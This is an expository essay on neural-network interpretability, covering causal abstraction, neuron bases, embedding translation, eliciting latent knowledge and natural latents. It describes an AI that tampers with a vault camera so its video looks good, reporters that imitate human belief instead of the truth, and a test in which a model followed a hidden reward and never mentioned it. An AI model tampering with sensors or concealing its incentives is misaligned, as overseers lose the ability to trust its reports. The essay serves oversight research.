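A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers in a layer are the activations of its neurons. Anyone with a copy of the network can read or overwrite any activation, whereas nobody can reach into a speck of radium chloride and give one atom the state of another. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that even this complete causal access does not settle which algorithm a network runs, unless we limit how we may re-describe the activations.

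### When a network counts as running an algorithm

Suppose a network sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in the first pair to get P, compares those in the second pair to get Q, and then checks whether P and Q are the same.

A network's correct answers don't show that it implements a particular algorithm, because other algorithms can give the same answers. According to the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if we can match the algorithm's variables with parts of the network's activity so that intervening to change a variable has the same effect as changing its counterpart.

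The usual test is an interchange intervention. In an example trial, both pairs match in the base input, so the answer is "yes", while the first pair differs in the source input. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base input but gives P the value it has on the source input. P is now "different" and Q is still "same", so the algorithm answers "no". The researcher then records the network activity matched with P on the source input, writes it over the corresponding activity on the base input, and lets the remaining layers run. If the network also answers "no", it agrees with the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such trials, on inputs held back for testing, in which the two agree.

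Sometimes particular neurons correspond to P. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network in which one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), where the numbers x₁ and x₂ represent the first two objects. Both neurons output zero exactly when the objects match, so together they correspond to P.

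Trained networks tend to spread such information over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that re-describes a layer's activity as a new list of numbers of the same length. They apply the map, overwrite the new numbers matched with P, reverse the map and let the network continue. In distributed alignment search, they decide in advance which new numbers go with which variable, then train the map to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues report that this method found the obvious algorithm in a network trained on the task of the two pairs. The map only had to rotate the activity, although an earlier search for groups of neurons that matched P and Q directly had failed.

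### A map that does the work itself

The danger is easiest to see in a tiny system adapted from one in the same paper. It stores P and the final answer A, but not Q, and its output is a copy of A. If we overwrite P with its value from another input, the output doesn't change, because nothing downstream depends on P. The system then agrees with the algorithm only when the two inputs have the same P, which is half the time if half of the first pairs match.

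Now add an alignment map that keeps P and replaces A with a value worked out from P and A:

| P | Stored answer A | Recovered Q |
|---|---|---|
| same | yes | same |
| same | no | different |
| different | yes | different |
| different | no | same |

The map is reversible, since P and Q together also determine A. In the base input, P is "same" and A is "yes", which the map turns into P "same" and Q "same". We overwrite P with "different" and apply the map in reverse, which changes the stored answer to "no". The output is then "no", as the algorithm requires, and the accuracy rises to 100%.

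But the system has no step that combines P with Q. We did that ourselves when we reversed the map, and wrote the result into A. A rotation could not have done this, because if we code each variable's two values as 1 and −1, Q is the product of P and A, and rotating a pair of numbers does not multiply them.

### The theorem and its proof

Sutter and colleagues proved that something similar is possible for almost any network and algorithm. Their first theorem makes five assumptions:

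1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Finite strings of text are countable.
2. No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activity that would lead to it as the network's clear first choice.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
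5. The network solves the task, so its outputs match the algorithm's.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map makes the network and the algorithm agree on every interchange intervention, including those that use values obtained from earlier interventions.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Only countably many states of a layer can arise, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each state its own number in every position of the new list. Any one position then identifies the state, and from the state we can look up the value of any variable the algorithm has computed so far.

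Suppose we now overwrite P's position with a code from the source input. In the resulting mixed list, one position identifies the source input and the others identify the base input. No single input produces this list, so we still have to choose which activity it stands for. We use the codes to work out what the algorithm would output after the swap, then let the list stand for some activity that the remaining layers turn into that output. By the third assumption, there are uncountably many such activities but only countably many mixed lists, so each list can have its own activity. The spare neuron carries the earlier values forward to the next layer.

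Newman made the objects in the drawer form a ring by listing the pairs that would make them one. We use the same trick here when we make the interventions agree by listing the activities that would make them agree. The assumptions also resemble the conditions in Ketland's theorem, which says that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if the theory fits the observed part of the world and the world contains the right number of unobserved things. Similarly, an algorithm matches a network if it fits the inputs and outputs and the network has enough neurons. Sutter and colleagues fix the map at both ends, so inputs and outputs keep their meaning, as "click" did.

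The result is therefore less sweeping than Newman's. An algorithm that adds numbers cannot match a network that compares pairs, because their outputs differ. But the theorem leaves open which of the many algorithms with the right outputs the network runs.

It also shows a limit to the causal remedy for Newman's problem. In the radium example, requiring "triggers" to stand for the causal relation left only one way to match atoms with clicks, but the atoms and clicks were already separate things. In a network, every intervention causes the output that follows it, but we still have to choose how to divide the activity into variables, and the causal requirement alone does not settle that choice.

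Putnam in 1988 and the philosopher John Searle in 1992 had already raised this difficulty, arguing that, on a simple account of computation, physical systems implement computations far too easily. Chalmers replied that each part of a computation must correspond to a separate part of the system, and that these parts must have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as an even stronger argument than Putnam's and Searle's, because its maps appear to satisfy causal requirements of this kind.

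### What the maps learned in practice

A map can be proved to exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing power. They began with a three-layer network, with 16 neurons per layer, that solved the two-pairs task almost perfectly. Matching neurons directly generally gave the worst results. With linear maps (rotations and reflections), accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, as it had in earlier work. This drop seemed to show where in the network the comparisons were easiest to find. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared and accuracy was close to its maximum in every layer. Non-linear maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

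The exception was an algorithm whose only inner variable is a copy of the first object. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map did not exceed 55% even on the 1.28 million examples used for training, but when the researchers trained it on only 1,000 examples, it reached 99% on them. The map was probably too small to store the enormous list that the proof requires.

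The researchers then tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In the sentence task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then has Kristi give something to the other person. The model should continue with the recipient's name, "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. If so, it outputs the second name, and otherwise the first. Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn the task.

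With non-linear maps, the accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. It was lower for the two small models after full training, so the algorithm fitted untrained models better than these two trained ones. The theorem does not cover the random models, because they fail the task and so violate the fifth assumption. They can still get a perfect score because the score counts only runs with an overwritten variable, and a powerful map can make those runs all produce the right name.

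The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate before, during and after this point, so its accuracy did not show what the model had learned. Simpler maps became more accurate as training went on, and the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance fairly closely.

These figures come from test sentences that were not used to train the maps. A trained map has to work on new sentences, and it could fail, unlike Newman's relation S, which is a finished list and gives no prediction about a fifth object in the drawer. However, the names in the test sentences had also appeared in training. When the training and test sentences used separate sets of names, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map was reasonably accurate.

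I find this the most useful result in the paper. A map that works as a lookup table has no entry for an unfamiliar name, but a trained model processes new names much like old ones, and the map can use that similarity. Still, the test covered one task and one model size. It distinguished a trained model from a random one, which is easier than distinguishing two algorithms a trained model might be running.

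### Restricting the map

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the recovery of Q in the small system above, and it has worked for many tasks, including arithmetic and tracking the state of a game. It assumes that networks encode concepts along straight directions in their activity space, an empirical hypothesis that may be false of some networks. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its length gives the position. As of 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear representation.

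Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice a dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss some of what a network does, but if we allow all maps, we will find whatever we look for. They add that linear maps sometimes got higher accuracy than the network achieved on the task, so even linear maps may add something that isn't in the network.

We could instead prefer simple maps and accept a more complicated one only if it matches much better. Lewis proposed a similar balance between truth and naturalness, which raises the same questions about how to measure simplicity and how much weight to give it. Interpretability researchers had already argued about this for probes, small models trained to read a variable off a network's activity. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the variable instead of reading it off. Researchers suggested several ways of penalising complex probes but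 never agreed on one. In the sentence task, we can at least compare a map's scores on trained and untrained models. If it does as well on the untrained model, its success is no evidence of what the training achieved.

Geiger and colleagues approach the problem through the interventions that a map allows. They say a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps. A larger class allows stranger interventions, such as the one on the small system that changed the stored answer in order to change P. They mention that these could be excluded as unnatural, in something like Lewis's sense, but they don't exclude them. They accept that, without restrictions on the maps, every large enough network implements every algorithm that has the right outputs. They think this minimal notion of implementation is still worth having, because even a bizarre map gives anyone who has it real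 control over the network's output.

In their view, the bizarre maps lack explanatory value. We want to know what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. For example, if a child who can compare shapes and faces has learned the general algorithm, the child should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down. An algorithm helps us predict this only if the system applies the old variables to the new inputs by itself, which is unlikely when those variables have little to do with how it works. The test with new names fits this account well. The paper's remark that Sutter and colleagues found the maps strikingly hard to learn fits less well, since it is true of the algorithm that copies the first object but not of the sentence task.

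Generalisation is a better criterion than a ban on non-linear maps, because we can test by experiment whether a given map generalises. The criterion leaves some indeterminacy, since two algorithms might predict the same behaviour on every input we care about. We also have to choose which new inputs count as the same task. Someone who thinks arrows are a different task will not count failure on arrows against the algorithm.

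Two papers from 2026 examine how much freedom remains after we have made some of these choices. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, assume that each concept already has its own block of numbers. They prove that we can re-describe each block separately in any reversible way, and then rearrange the numbers, without disturbing any match between blocks and concepts, as long as we track where each block went. Any other reversible re-description destroys at least one possible match. Their example of a harmful one replaces the first of two binary values with a value that depends on both, much like the map between A and Q. Researchers who have found the right blocks therefore need not worry about the coordinates inside them. But the theorem takes the blocks as given, so it does not solve the original problem of choosing them.

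In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks run the same algorithm without trying to name it. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, measured how well a linear transformation could turn one network's activity into another's, and used the results to calculate a similarity score between 0 and 1. Networks that ran the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. On a sentence task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task by different mechanisms.

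This is good evidence that linear similarity can track real differences between algorithms, since the researchers knew the right answers in the first experiment. The method works because they fixed in advance which kind of similarity counts. Without that choice, Newman's problem returns. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Maxime Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can fit the same network, and several parts of a network can fit the same algorithm.

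### Whether neurons are the natural parts

The network's own computation may determine which parts we should start from. Many layers apply a simple function to each neuron separately, for instance by replacing every negative activation with zero. This turns activations of 3 and −1 into 3 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by a quarter turn, we get 1 and 3, which the function doesn't change, and rotating back gives 3 and −1. The rotation changes the result, so it is not a symmetry of what the layer does, but reordering the neurons is. This gives us a reason to start from neurons that does not depend on which concepts we find natural.

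For years, most researchers thought that neurons made poor units. A famous neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Researchers had also found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the same model. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

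Supporting evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a language model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, though these inputs have little else in common. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

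Other work concerns how many neurons matter at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to break activity down into interpretable features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in parts of one large model, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. A pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same standard to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so anyone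 following a single prediction has many more neurons to read in the larger model.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and *Media Monitor* reports doubts about it. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks it is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

If neurons are the right parts, there are far fewer possible matches. We can assign the neurons in a layer of 16 to P, Q or neither in 3¹⁶ ways, or about 43 million. A computer could try all of these, whereas there are infinitely many reversible maps. But a legible neuron need not correspond to a variable in any algorithm we have thought of, and facts about the Gospels may depend on many neurons together, as Shone and Dunlap found for facts in general. In the experiments on the two pairs, matching neurons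 directly worked worst. The recent findings make neurons a reasonable place to start describing a network, but they do not yet show how to group neurons into the steps of a computation.

### Translation without paired examples

Matching by structure has worked remarkably well in one area, text embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Its developers train it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. They usually measure how similar two vectors are with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two models give the same text entirely different numbers. The usual way to translate between them is to run both models on the same texts and learn a mapping from the resulting pairs of vectors.

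Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between two models' vectors without any paired examples. They took one model's vectors for one set of texts and the other model's vectors for different texts, then trained a translator on them. Its output had to be indistinguishable from the second model's real vectors, translating a vector there and back had to return the original, and texts that were similar before translation had to be similar afterwards. For the best pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the second model's own vectors for the same texts. In the best cases, the translator matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors without error.

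The training took a lot of compute and was unstable, and some runs failed. Later in 2025, Guy Dar showed in *mini-vec2vec* that a linear transformation does nearly the same job much more reliably. So the success did not depend on a map powerful enough to align anything with anything.

Jha and colleagues were inspired by *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike in which images they represented as similar. They also compared language models with vision models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each of 1,024 items, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours among the captions were also among its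 ten nearest neighbours among the pictures. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. This is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance but far from convergence, and Huh and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether the remaining gap was noise or a genuine difference.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks, even when the networks are no more alike. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained. That remaining agreement may simply reflect the fact that today's models are all trained on photographs, text and code that people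 produced. This would be enough to translate between the models, but not to conclude that any intelligent system would arrive at the same representation.

This is consistent with Newman's objection. Suppose one model gives a soup recipe and a stew recipe a similarity of 0.9, the stew recipe and a tax form 0.4, and the soup recipe and the tax form 0.2. A second model has vectors x, y and z for the same three texts, in an unknown order. Their similarities are 0.85 for y and z, 0.45 for x and y, and 0.25 for x and z. Of the six ways to pair the texts with the vectors, only one comes close to preserving the similarities. It pairs the stew recipe with y, the soup recipe with z and the tax form with x. If all three similarities were equal within each model, all six pairings would fit equally well. Any of the six could also be made to fit if we could invent a new similarity relation for the second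 model.

Jha and colleagues could not invent a relation to make the two models match, because cosine similarity was given in advance for both. The embeddings of a large collection of human texts also form a lopsided cloud with few symmetries, so there are few ways to lay one model's cloud over the other's. Newman agreed that structure carries a great deal of information in such a case. The clouds have nearly the same shape, which is a discovery about embedding models that could have turned out otherwise.

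The translation reveals what a vector is about only if someone can connect vectors in one of the spaces to known texts. Jha and colleagues were partly concerned with security, because companies often store embeddings of private documents. They showed that a thief who has only the vectors can translate them into the space of a familiar model and then recover information about the documents. This works because the thief can run the familiar model on texts they understand and see which vectors it produces. A thief with two sets of stolen vectors and no model to run could discover that the sets match, but not what the documents in either set are about.

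## Translating a human question into an AI's world model

The owner of a diamond asks an AI system whether the diamond is in the vault. The AI's world model is detailed enough to predict what the vault's camera will show, but we can't tell from accurate predictions alone which part of the model the question is about. The answer should depend on the part that represents the diamond, because an answer based on the part that represents the camera image can be wrong if someone has tampered with the camera.

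### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and moving parts, too complicated for a person to follow. One component, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that would follow. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera while a robber walks out, and the video looks just as good.

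To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads this computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

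Training could produce two different reporters. A direct translator works out the human concept from the predictor's own variables. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether there is a diamond at any point inside the vault. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. People can label only the cases they understand, and both reporters give the same answers on those.

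### From 12,870 candidates to one

Suppose the AI's world model has only four yes/no variables: whether the diamond is present, whether the camera shows a diamond, whether the door is locked and whether it is night. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible situations. The reporter has to find the set of situations in which the answer to the owner's question is "yes".

A single yes/no property has no structure apart from the number of situations in which it holds. The diamond is present in 8 of the 16 situations, so from structure alone we can learn only that the right set has 8 members. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 situations from 16, and these include both the set in which the diamond is present and the set in which it is night.

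Now let people label the situations they can judge, those in which the camera can be trusted:

| Diamond | Camera shows a diamond | Number of situations | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | yes | 4 | yes |
| absent | no | 4 | no |
| absent | yes | 4 | none |
| present | no | 4 | none |

The eight labels identify four of the eight "yes" situations. The other four must be among the eight unlabelled situations, and there are 70 ways to choose them.

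Most of these 70 sets are arbitrary groupings, such as one that counts a faked image as a diamond at night but not by day. We can exclude them by requiring the answer to depend on a single variable. Two candidates then remain, "diamond present" and "camera shows a diamond", which correspond to the direct translator and the human simulator. Both the diamond and its image normally help cause people to say "yes", so this is another case where we don't know which causal link a word stands for.

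One more verdict decides between them. Someone opens the vault while the camera shows a diamond, finds the pedestal empty and labels that situation "no". Only "diamond present" fits that label. Without the single-variable requirement, the same verdict would still have left 35 of the 70 sets.

### Labels for harder cases

The decisive label came from a faked image that someone detected, but Christiano and colleagues worry about tampering that nobody can detect. To test ways of getting better labels, they play a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that method would produce a bad reporter.

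The builder might have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws, the operator may exploit one that the observers never thought to check. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get this case wrong. The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter would match every label but miss an attack based on facts about transistors that no human knows.

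The builder can then suggest that AI assistants teach people those facts. The breaker replies that training a predictor may be a far more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process of explaining it to people, so human understanding would fall behind. Finally, people could adopt whatever model predicts best, even if they could not have discovered it. But that model might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, and they would have to translate it before they could label anything.

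*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgements of varying quality, each labelled with its quality, and then asking for the judgement of an ideal evaluator. For the vault, we might use some evaluators who have only the camera, some who also have a scale under the pedestal, and some who can open the door. As the evaluators improve, their answers get closer to the truth about the diamond, but also to what the best-equipped human would believe, which was the breaker's counterexample to the trusted operator. The method works only if the model extends the series towards the truth.

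Automated ontology identification is a hypothetical procedure that would guarantee the right extension. An ontology here is the set of things and properties that a world model represents. Given a predictor and labels for easy cases, the procedure would return a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy ones.

If such a procedure exists, its new "yes" answers are sure to be right, so we can add them to the labels and run it again. As long as we can keep finding predictors that compute something useful about the remaining cases, this process stops only when every case has a correct answer. A small set of easy labels would then be enough to determine how a human concept applies in every case.

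That is hard to believe when the right answer depends on what people care about. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its mirror image. Every organ looks normal, but the dog will starve, because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. A person who asked whether the dog was healthy would not want to hear "yes". But a mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. Labels for ordinary dogs and diamonds give the procedure no basis for treating the two mirror images differently.

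One reply is to exclude ambiguous cases. Christiano and colleagues ask only about questions with unambiguous answers, and a planner could avoid any plan that the reporter flags as ambiguous. This is reasonable for the vault, where a diamond can be plainly gone even if nobody can see that. But the reporter must still identify which cases are ambiguous, and the mirror-image dog would not look ambiguous to someone who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules.

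The four-variable model shows how much the guarantees assume. If we drop the requirement that the answer be "yes" in exactly eight situations, 2⁸ = 256 sets of "yes" situations fit the eight labels. The first guarantee excludes every set that contains a faked image, which leaves 16. One of the 16 contains no situations outside the labelled ones, so it fails the second guarantee. The remaining 15 fit the labels no better than the other 241 do, so anyone who offers the guarantees must know something about the predictor, or about diamonds, that is not in the labels.

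### Recoding the model

The single-variable requirement did most of the work in the vault example, and it depends on how the model stores its information. Suppose we rewrite the model so that its first variable records whether the diamond and the camera disagree, instead of whether the diamond is present:

| Diamond | Camera shows a diamond | Diamond and camera disagree |
|---|---|---|
| present | yes | no |
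| absent | no | no |
| absent | yes | yes |
| present | no | yes |

The new model distinguishes the same 16 situations and makes the same predictions. It loses no information, because the last two columns together determine whether the diamond is present. A network might well store things this way. It has to output the camera image, so it needs a variable for the image, and it may represent the diamond only as a correction to that image.

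If we now look for a single variable that fits the eight labels, only the camera image does. The same test earlier left the diamond as a candidate, but now it excludes the diamond before anyone has looked at a faked image. If someone then opens the vault and finds the pedestal empty, no single variable fits, but two sets that depend on two variables do. In the first set, the answer is "yes" when the camera shows a diamond and there is no disagreement. In the second, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of the two variables is "yes", which is the diamond again. To choose between these sets, we need either the count of eight or another verdict, this time on a hidden diamond.

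The diamond is as natural a thing to ask about as before. Only the code has changed, so a short description in the machine's code doesn't show that a property is natural. Lewis measured the length of a definition written in terms of perfectly natural properties, whereas a program that searches a network for short translations measures length in terms of whatever variables training produced. Sun and Toneva accept that interpretations of networks in general depend on the choice of variables in a similar way. They argue that we must fix a set of variables before we can compare what two networks do, because at some level of description we can translate almost anything into almost anything else.

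Christiano and colleagues met the same difficulty when they considered penalising complicated reporters, in the hope that a translator would be simpler than a simulation of a whole human mind. But the human simulator's complexity depends only on the human, while the translator's grows with the difference between human concepts and the predictor's variables, which has no obvious limit. If the predictor works with fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to solid objects. For a large enough predictor, the human simulator is therefore simpler.

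Another attempt penalised slow reporters and reporters that read variables computed late. A human simulator has to wait for the predicted video, whereas a translator can stop once the diamond's location has been computed. However, a competent robber might disable the camera first and decide later whether to steal anything. The owner's belief is then settled before the diamond's fate, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

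Penalising reporters that work with many different predictors does better than a brevity penalty on the recoded model. The rule "read the camera variable" gives plausible answers with either version of our model. The rule "read the first variable" finds the diamond in the original and gives nonsense in the recoded version, while "exactly one of the first two" does the reverse. So the penalty favours a translator in both cases. But a human simulator can escape it by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers for all the others. Christiano and colleagues found counterexamples of this kind to every penalty they tried, though they thought some of the ideas might work in combination. They count a method as a failure if it fails in any plausible world, so their counterexamples don't show how likely training is to produce a bad reporter.

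### Natural latents

Children learn a new word from a handful of examples. Someone who considered all 12,870 sets equally likely might need labels for 15 of the 16 situations to be certain what "diamond in the vault" means. Children must therefore favour some candidates before they hear the word. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses this observation to motivate a theory of which concepts different minds will share. The paper is part of a line of work on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world lends itself to certain summaries, so very different minds will use roughly the same ones.

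They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. To explain how these are related, each agent uses a latent variable, meaning one that is not itself among the observations. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
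- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from either observation alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an example. We can estimate it from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives us almost no further information about a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent variable is natural, then it is a function of any latent variable of Bob's that meets the mediation condition. Given Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's variable, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So once we know Bob's variable, Alice's has only one possible value.

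They also prove the converse. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since each trivially meets the mediation condition. For a guarantee to cover both choices, Alice must be able to work out her variable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

This avoids the recoding problem. Whether a variable is natural depends on its statistical relations to the observations, which don't change with how a machine stores the variable. If "diamond present" meets the conditions in the original model, "exactly one of the first two variables" meets them in the recoded model. The theorem also holds X₁ and X₂ fixed, much as the Ramsey sentence kept the meaning of "click".

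In the vault, let X₁ be the camera image and X₂ the reading of a scale under the pedestal. But if the redundancy condition holds exactly, the camera is never wrong, and there is nothing to elicit. Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow small errors, which they measure in bits. Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be present or absent, and the camera and the scale are each wrong one time in a thousand, independently of each other. The camera image leaves, on average, only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence is very nearly a natural latent.

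Bob, here the AI, may still use the camera image as his latent variable. The theorem then guarantees that we can nearly always work out from the image whether the diamond is present, but the errors all occur in the situations the owner is worried about. These may be rare at first, but an AI that searches for actions that produce good-looking videos could make them common.

A defender could choose better observations, such as the light leaving two different faces of the diamond. But finding those faces in the AI's model is another translation problem. Wentworth and Lorell say that the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and that agents "still need to do the hard work" of matching words to latent variables. In the gas example, too, someone has to choose chunks that are large enough and far enough apart.

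*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes another reason to expect shared concepts: fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a single task. The paper finds it unclear how far convergence extends.

### Changing the model and watching what follows

Researchers can also overwrite a variable and see which predictions change. Suppose that a jeweller will open the vault in the morning, and that the model predicts what the jeweller will find. We change one stored variable at a time and leave the others alone:

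| Version | Variable changed | Predicted camera image | Predicted finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | diamond present | same | changes |
| original | camera shows a diamond | changes | same |
| recoded | diamond and camera disagree | same | changes |
| recoded | camera shows a diamond | changes | changes |

In the original model, the test separates the diamond from its image perfectly. In the recoded model, changing the camera variable also moves the diamond, because the disagreement variable stays fixed. A researcher who tried this only on honest images would conclude that the camera variable controls what the jeweller finds, just as a diamond variable should. The disagreement variable is the only one that changes the jeweller's finding and nothing else, but its value matches the diamond's in only half of the situations. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about what unrestricted maps can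 make a network appear to compute shows how far this freedom to recode extends.

We could work out how the model represents the diamond by recording what it predicts for every combination of the two variables. This method works because we already understand "the jeweller finds a diamond". It would not help if the AI's plan also involved fooling the jeweller.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used interventions to test English descriptions of a language model's activity. In their system, a verbaliser turns the list of numbers at one point in the model into a short text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so nobody has to label what the numbers mean.

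In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but a hidden instruction showed a reward for even ones. It nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's description and used the reconstructor to turn that edit into a change in the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit did not tell the model to prefer odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the description had captured something about the reward. In another test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, and the edit worked about half the time.

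### Concepts with no counterpart

Newman's argument gives a human word too many counterparts in an AI's world model, but some researchers fear that a powerful AI's model may contain none. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes this view as John Wentworth understands it from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. If the AI's concepts are alien enough, a faithful translation of "human" or "diamond" might be too long to fit inside the system, and no instruction in human terms could then be reliable. Wentworth gives this view a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent.

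According to a reply to that essay, which a later commenter attributes to Yudkowsky, an AI should have recognisable thoughts about electrons. Its concepts should overlap less with ours when they are tied to action, and least when they are reflective, because the boundaries of reflective concepts depend on the thinker. An AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", for instance, because ease is not a feature of its surroundings and it may have nothing like effort. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues instead that everyday concepts such as "dog" and "table" are likely to survive, since there may be no better way to tell which things are dogs, but that theoretical concepts are likely to be replaced, as physicists have replaced those of the ancient Greeks. It adds that an AI will probably invent many specialised concepts for its own tasks, much as people invented "pawn" for chess.

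On both views, the diamond is a fairly safe case. "Tampering" is less safe, because the difference between tampering with a camera and repairing it depends on what people want the camera for. Christiano and colleagues worry more about a messy model, with parts that a human would not recognise as concepts, than about one built on unfamiliar physics.

A model lacks a counterpart to a human word only if it fails to distinguish cases that the word distinguishes. Any set of the 16 situations has a description in either version of our model, although some descriptions are long. If we deleted the first variable, no description of any length would distinguish a real diamond from a faked image, but that model would also predict the jeweller's morning badly. So the realistic fear is that the translation exists but is too long to find or check, and we cannot tell its length from the quality of the model's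 predictions.

### Reading out what people cannot check

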